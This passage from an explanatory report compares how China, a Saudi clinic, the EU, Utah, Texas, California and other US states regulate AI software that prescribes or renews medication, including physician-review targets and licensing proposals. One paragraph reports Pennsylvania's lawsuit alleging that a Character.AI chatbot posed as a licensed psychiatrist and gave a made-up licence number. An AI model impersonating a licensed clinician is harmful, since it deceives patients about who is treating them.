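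Provincial and city health authorities do much of the enforcement. Online hospitals must connect to their province's monitoring platform, and some authorities have repeated the ban in their own rules. In August 2023 Beijing published draft rules that would require doctors to write prescriptions themselves and pharmacists to check them before patients received them (Zhang, *Beijing to Toughen Rules on Online Diagnosis and Treatment, Ban AI-Generated Prescriptions*, 2023). Hunan province issued a similar ban in 2025. Global Times' *Banning AI from prescribing medicines aims to safeguard people's health* acknowledges that such a ban may look "conservative", but cites health experts who consider a doctor's judgement irreplaceable.

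Hunan may have repeated the national ban because hospitals were ignoring it, or because chatbots had become popular. It is unclear how often the authorities have punished anyone. A doctor who signs whatever the software proposes would be hard to catch, because the record looks much the same as one from a doctor who thought about the case.

### Saudi Arabia's AI clinic

In April 2025 the Shanghai company Synyi AI and the Almoosa Health Group opened a clinic in Al-Ahsa, eastern Saudi Arabia. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet to software called Dr. Hua, which asks further questions and proposes a treatment. Gulf News' *Inside Saudi Arabia’s AI doctor clinic* describes the software as able to diagnose and prescribe independently.

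The Saudi clinic uses prior review rather than autonomous prescribing. A human physician reviews and signs the software's recommendations, according to The Decoder's *A Tencent-backed startup has brought an AI doctor to the clinic*. Business Standard, citing Bloomberg, reports that doctors don't examine patients on routine visits, so the physician relies on evidence that others have gathered, as Nolla's reviewers do. The Saudi reviewers have more evidence than Nolla's because assistants at the clinic can take X-rays and heart recordings.

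The clinic began with about 30 respiratory conditions, such as asthma and sore throats. Synyi planned to extend the list to about 50, including some skin conditions, and to use data from the pilot to apply for regulatory approval. It is unclear whether Saudi regulators have since granted it, or whether the clinic still operates.

### The European Union

EU law governs the software but mostly leaves prescribing to the member states. Ireland, for example, lets specially trained nurses prescribe, while some other member states do not. A member state could in principle pass a law letting software prescribe for its own patients.

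Those prescriptions would probably be of little use abroad. A 2011 directive requires pharmacies to recognise prescriptions from other EU countries, but it defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession, which software is not.

A company would need permission to prescribe and also a CE mark under the EU's medical device rules, which Turkey copied. The AI Act's human oversight rules require that people be able to monitor the system and override or stop it. They don't require a doctor to approve each output, so they wouldn't necessarily rule out something like the later stages of Nolla's pilot. These rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

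EU data protection law is a bigger obstacle. It generally bars fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. If the decision uses health data, the company needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In Turkey, Elif could object only after the app had made an unfavourable decision, whereas in Germany or France the company would need her consent first. In either of those two countries, a national law would still have to allow the prescription.

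### Utah's agreement with Legion Health

Each American state, like each EU country, decides who may prescribe. Utah grants exceptions one company at a time, and its second agreement on prescription renewals is with Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic. The two signed it in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). The pilot had not started as of 2 December. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans to launch it by the end of the year.

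In Utah, Legion Health's software can renew a patient's prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, at the same dose. The patient must be stable, have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist and have spent no time in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The software can't start a drug, change a dose, or renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives) or any controlled substance. It must refer the patient to a clinician if the patient asks, or if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

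The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set much stricter targets for Legion than for the other two companies. A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before it goes to the pharmacy, and Legion's software must match the physician's decision more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after they go to the pharmacy, with a target above 99%, and then make random checks each month. Nolla's target is only 95%, and Doctronic's agreement with the office sets no figure.

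If the rate covers all 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. Doctronic's software would almost certainly have failed, because its first reviewers endorsed 91% of the renewals it recommended, which would mean more than 20 disagreements in 250. Even software with a true rate of 97%, Doctronic's score after second opinions, would have only about a 13% chance of passing the first phase.

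Legion's patients should be easier, since the agreement excludes most of the difficult ones. But two careful psychiatrists might well disagree about more than one patient in 50, so a score above 98% could also mean that the reviewers were lenient. Regulators have no settled standard. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for software that detects sepsis, and answered, "We don't know".

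Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist, told Drug Topics (2026) that AI shouldn't renew psychiatric drugs because a sudden event in a patient's life may require a change in treatment. The software is supposed to pass such patients to a clinician, but it can do so only if they mention the event. Someone who is becoming suicidal may hide it, and a psychiatrist who knows them is more likely to notice. But people who suddenly stop an antidepressant can have unpleasant withdrawal symptoms and may relapse, so a late renewal is also a risk. The Office estimates that up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to mental health care.

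Legion may take a long time to reach the later phases. In July Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to the Associated Press, but in early November a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, according to Tanner.

### Exemption schemes in other states

Texas has the closest equivalent to Utah's scheme. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, set up a "sandbox", a programme in which companies can test AI with temporary relief from some state rules. No use of it had been publicly reported by July 2026, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Outside the sandbox, health practitioners may use AI in diagnosis and treatment but must tell patients in writing, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*.

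Arizona created a sandbox in 2018 and Wyoming in 2019. Manatt Health lists both among general innovation or financial technology programmes, which aren't specific to AI. It is unclear whether either could exempt a company from prescribing rules, so their existence is not evidence that AI can prescribe in either state.

Connecticut has ordered a plan for an AI sandbox by January 2028, including a study of whether several states could recognise one another's tests. Mutual recognition would spare companies repeated applications, but it would also let one state's lenient reviewers affect patients in the others unless the states first agreed on what a pilot has to prove.

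### States that restrict AI in medicine

California has adopted the broadest restriction. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). From 1 January 2027, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function legally reserved for licensed professionals. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026) adds that AI may not direct unlicensed staff to perform these functions, and that licensing boards will enforce the law.

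This clearly covers prescribing, but the word "independently" leaves room for decision support and probably for prior review. A company selling an app directly to patients might argue that it isn't a clinic or a doctor's office, but that would be a poor defence because it would expose the company to a charge of practising medicine without a licence.

The law also requires employers to take reasonable steps to protect the independent judgement of clinicians who use decision-support software, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), which covers the bill's July version. But on the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed another bill on protecting clinicians who override such software, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports. Doctors may therefore have less protection than the law seems to promise if their employer wants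 them to follow the software's suggestions.

In Illinois, the General Assembly's *SB2993* (2026) would explicitly bar doctors from letting AI prescribe unless they kept "full control and responsibility" for the prescription. Nolla's later stages would probably fail that test, since doctors can't control a prescription they haven't seen. The bill isn't law, and its last listed action was in February 2026.

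More states have restricted AI in mental health care. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. According to StateScoop, Illinois's August 2025 law bars AI from providing therapy or making clinical decisions in it. Colorado and Maine let therapists use AI for support but not for independent decisions about treatment. It is unclear whether these laws would stop a service like Legion's, which renews prescriptions but doesn't offer therapy.

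States may not need new laws to stop chatbots from posing as doctors. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI under its existing Medical Practice Act, because a chatbot had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist and given a made-up licence number. The state wants a court order without having to prove that any patient was harmed. No court had ruled on the claim by July, according to Manatt Health. If Pennsylvania wins, other states could use their own licensing laws in the same way.

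### Could a state license the software itself?

In 2026, lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa proposed bills to license a new kind of provider, a company that treats patients through AI, and to create a board to supervise it. Neither bill passed. Both followed a model from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Iowa's bill reserved seats on the board for a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse, among others.

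The institute published a new version on 25 September. It would give a company a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if its software performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) points out that the company would get the provisional licence automatically, on its own sworn statement, if the state didn't decide on its application within 90 days.

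That deadline is the proposal's worst feature, because a new board with a long queue of applications could end up licensing software that nobody had examined. In other respects the proposal improves on Utah's approach. Legislators would have to vote openly for AI prescribing, and the company would have the same relationship with its patients as a recognised provider, which should make it easier to hold responsible. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah's pilot for repeat prescriptions already amounts to "giving something that is not human a medical license".

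Another approach needs no such licence. In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its software, which talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits their clinician sets. Manatt Health describes this as the first such clearance for a product with a patient-facing language model. The clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the software makes a much smaller decision than Nolla's does.

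### The rules side by side

The table gives the position on 6 December 2026, except for the Saudi clinic, whose entry describes its launch in 2025.

| Place | What AI may do | Who signs | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Advise a doctor, but not generate prescriptions | The treating doctor | National trial rules of February 2022 |
| Saudi Arabia (one clinic) | Question patients, diagnose and draft a treatment plan | A physician, before treatment | A pilot meant to support an application for approval |
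| European Union | Advise, if the software meets device and data rules | Whoever national law allows to prescribe | National law, plus EU rules on the software |
| California | Advise; from January 2027 an express ban on independent clinical work applies | A licensed prescriber | Licensing law and AB 1979 |
| Texas | Help with diagnosis and treatment if the patient is told | A licensed prescriber | Licensing law and the 2026 AI act |
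| Utah | Renew some prescriptions and treat mild to moderate acne, in approved pilots | A named physician, who may review only afterwards in later stages | Temporary agreements under the state's AI Policy Act |
| Turkey | Advise a doctor and draft a prescription | A doctor, or a dentist for dental care | Law No. 1219 |
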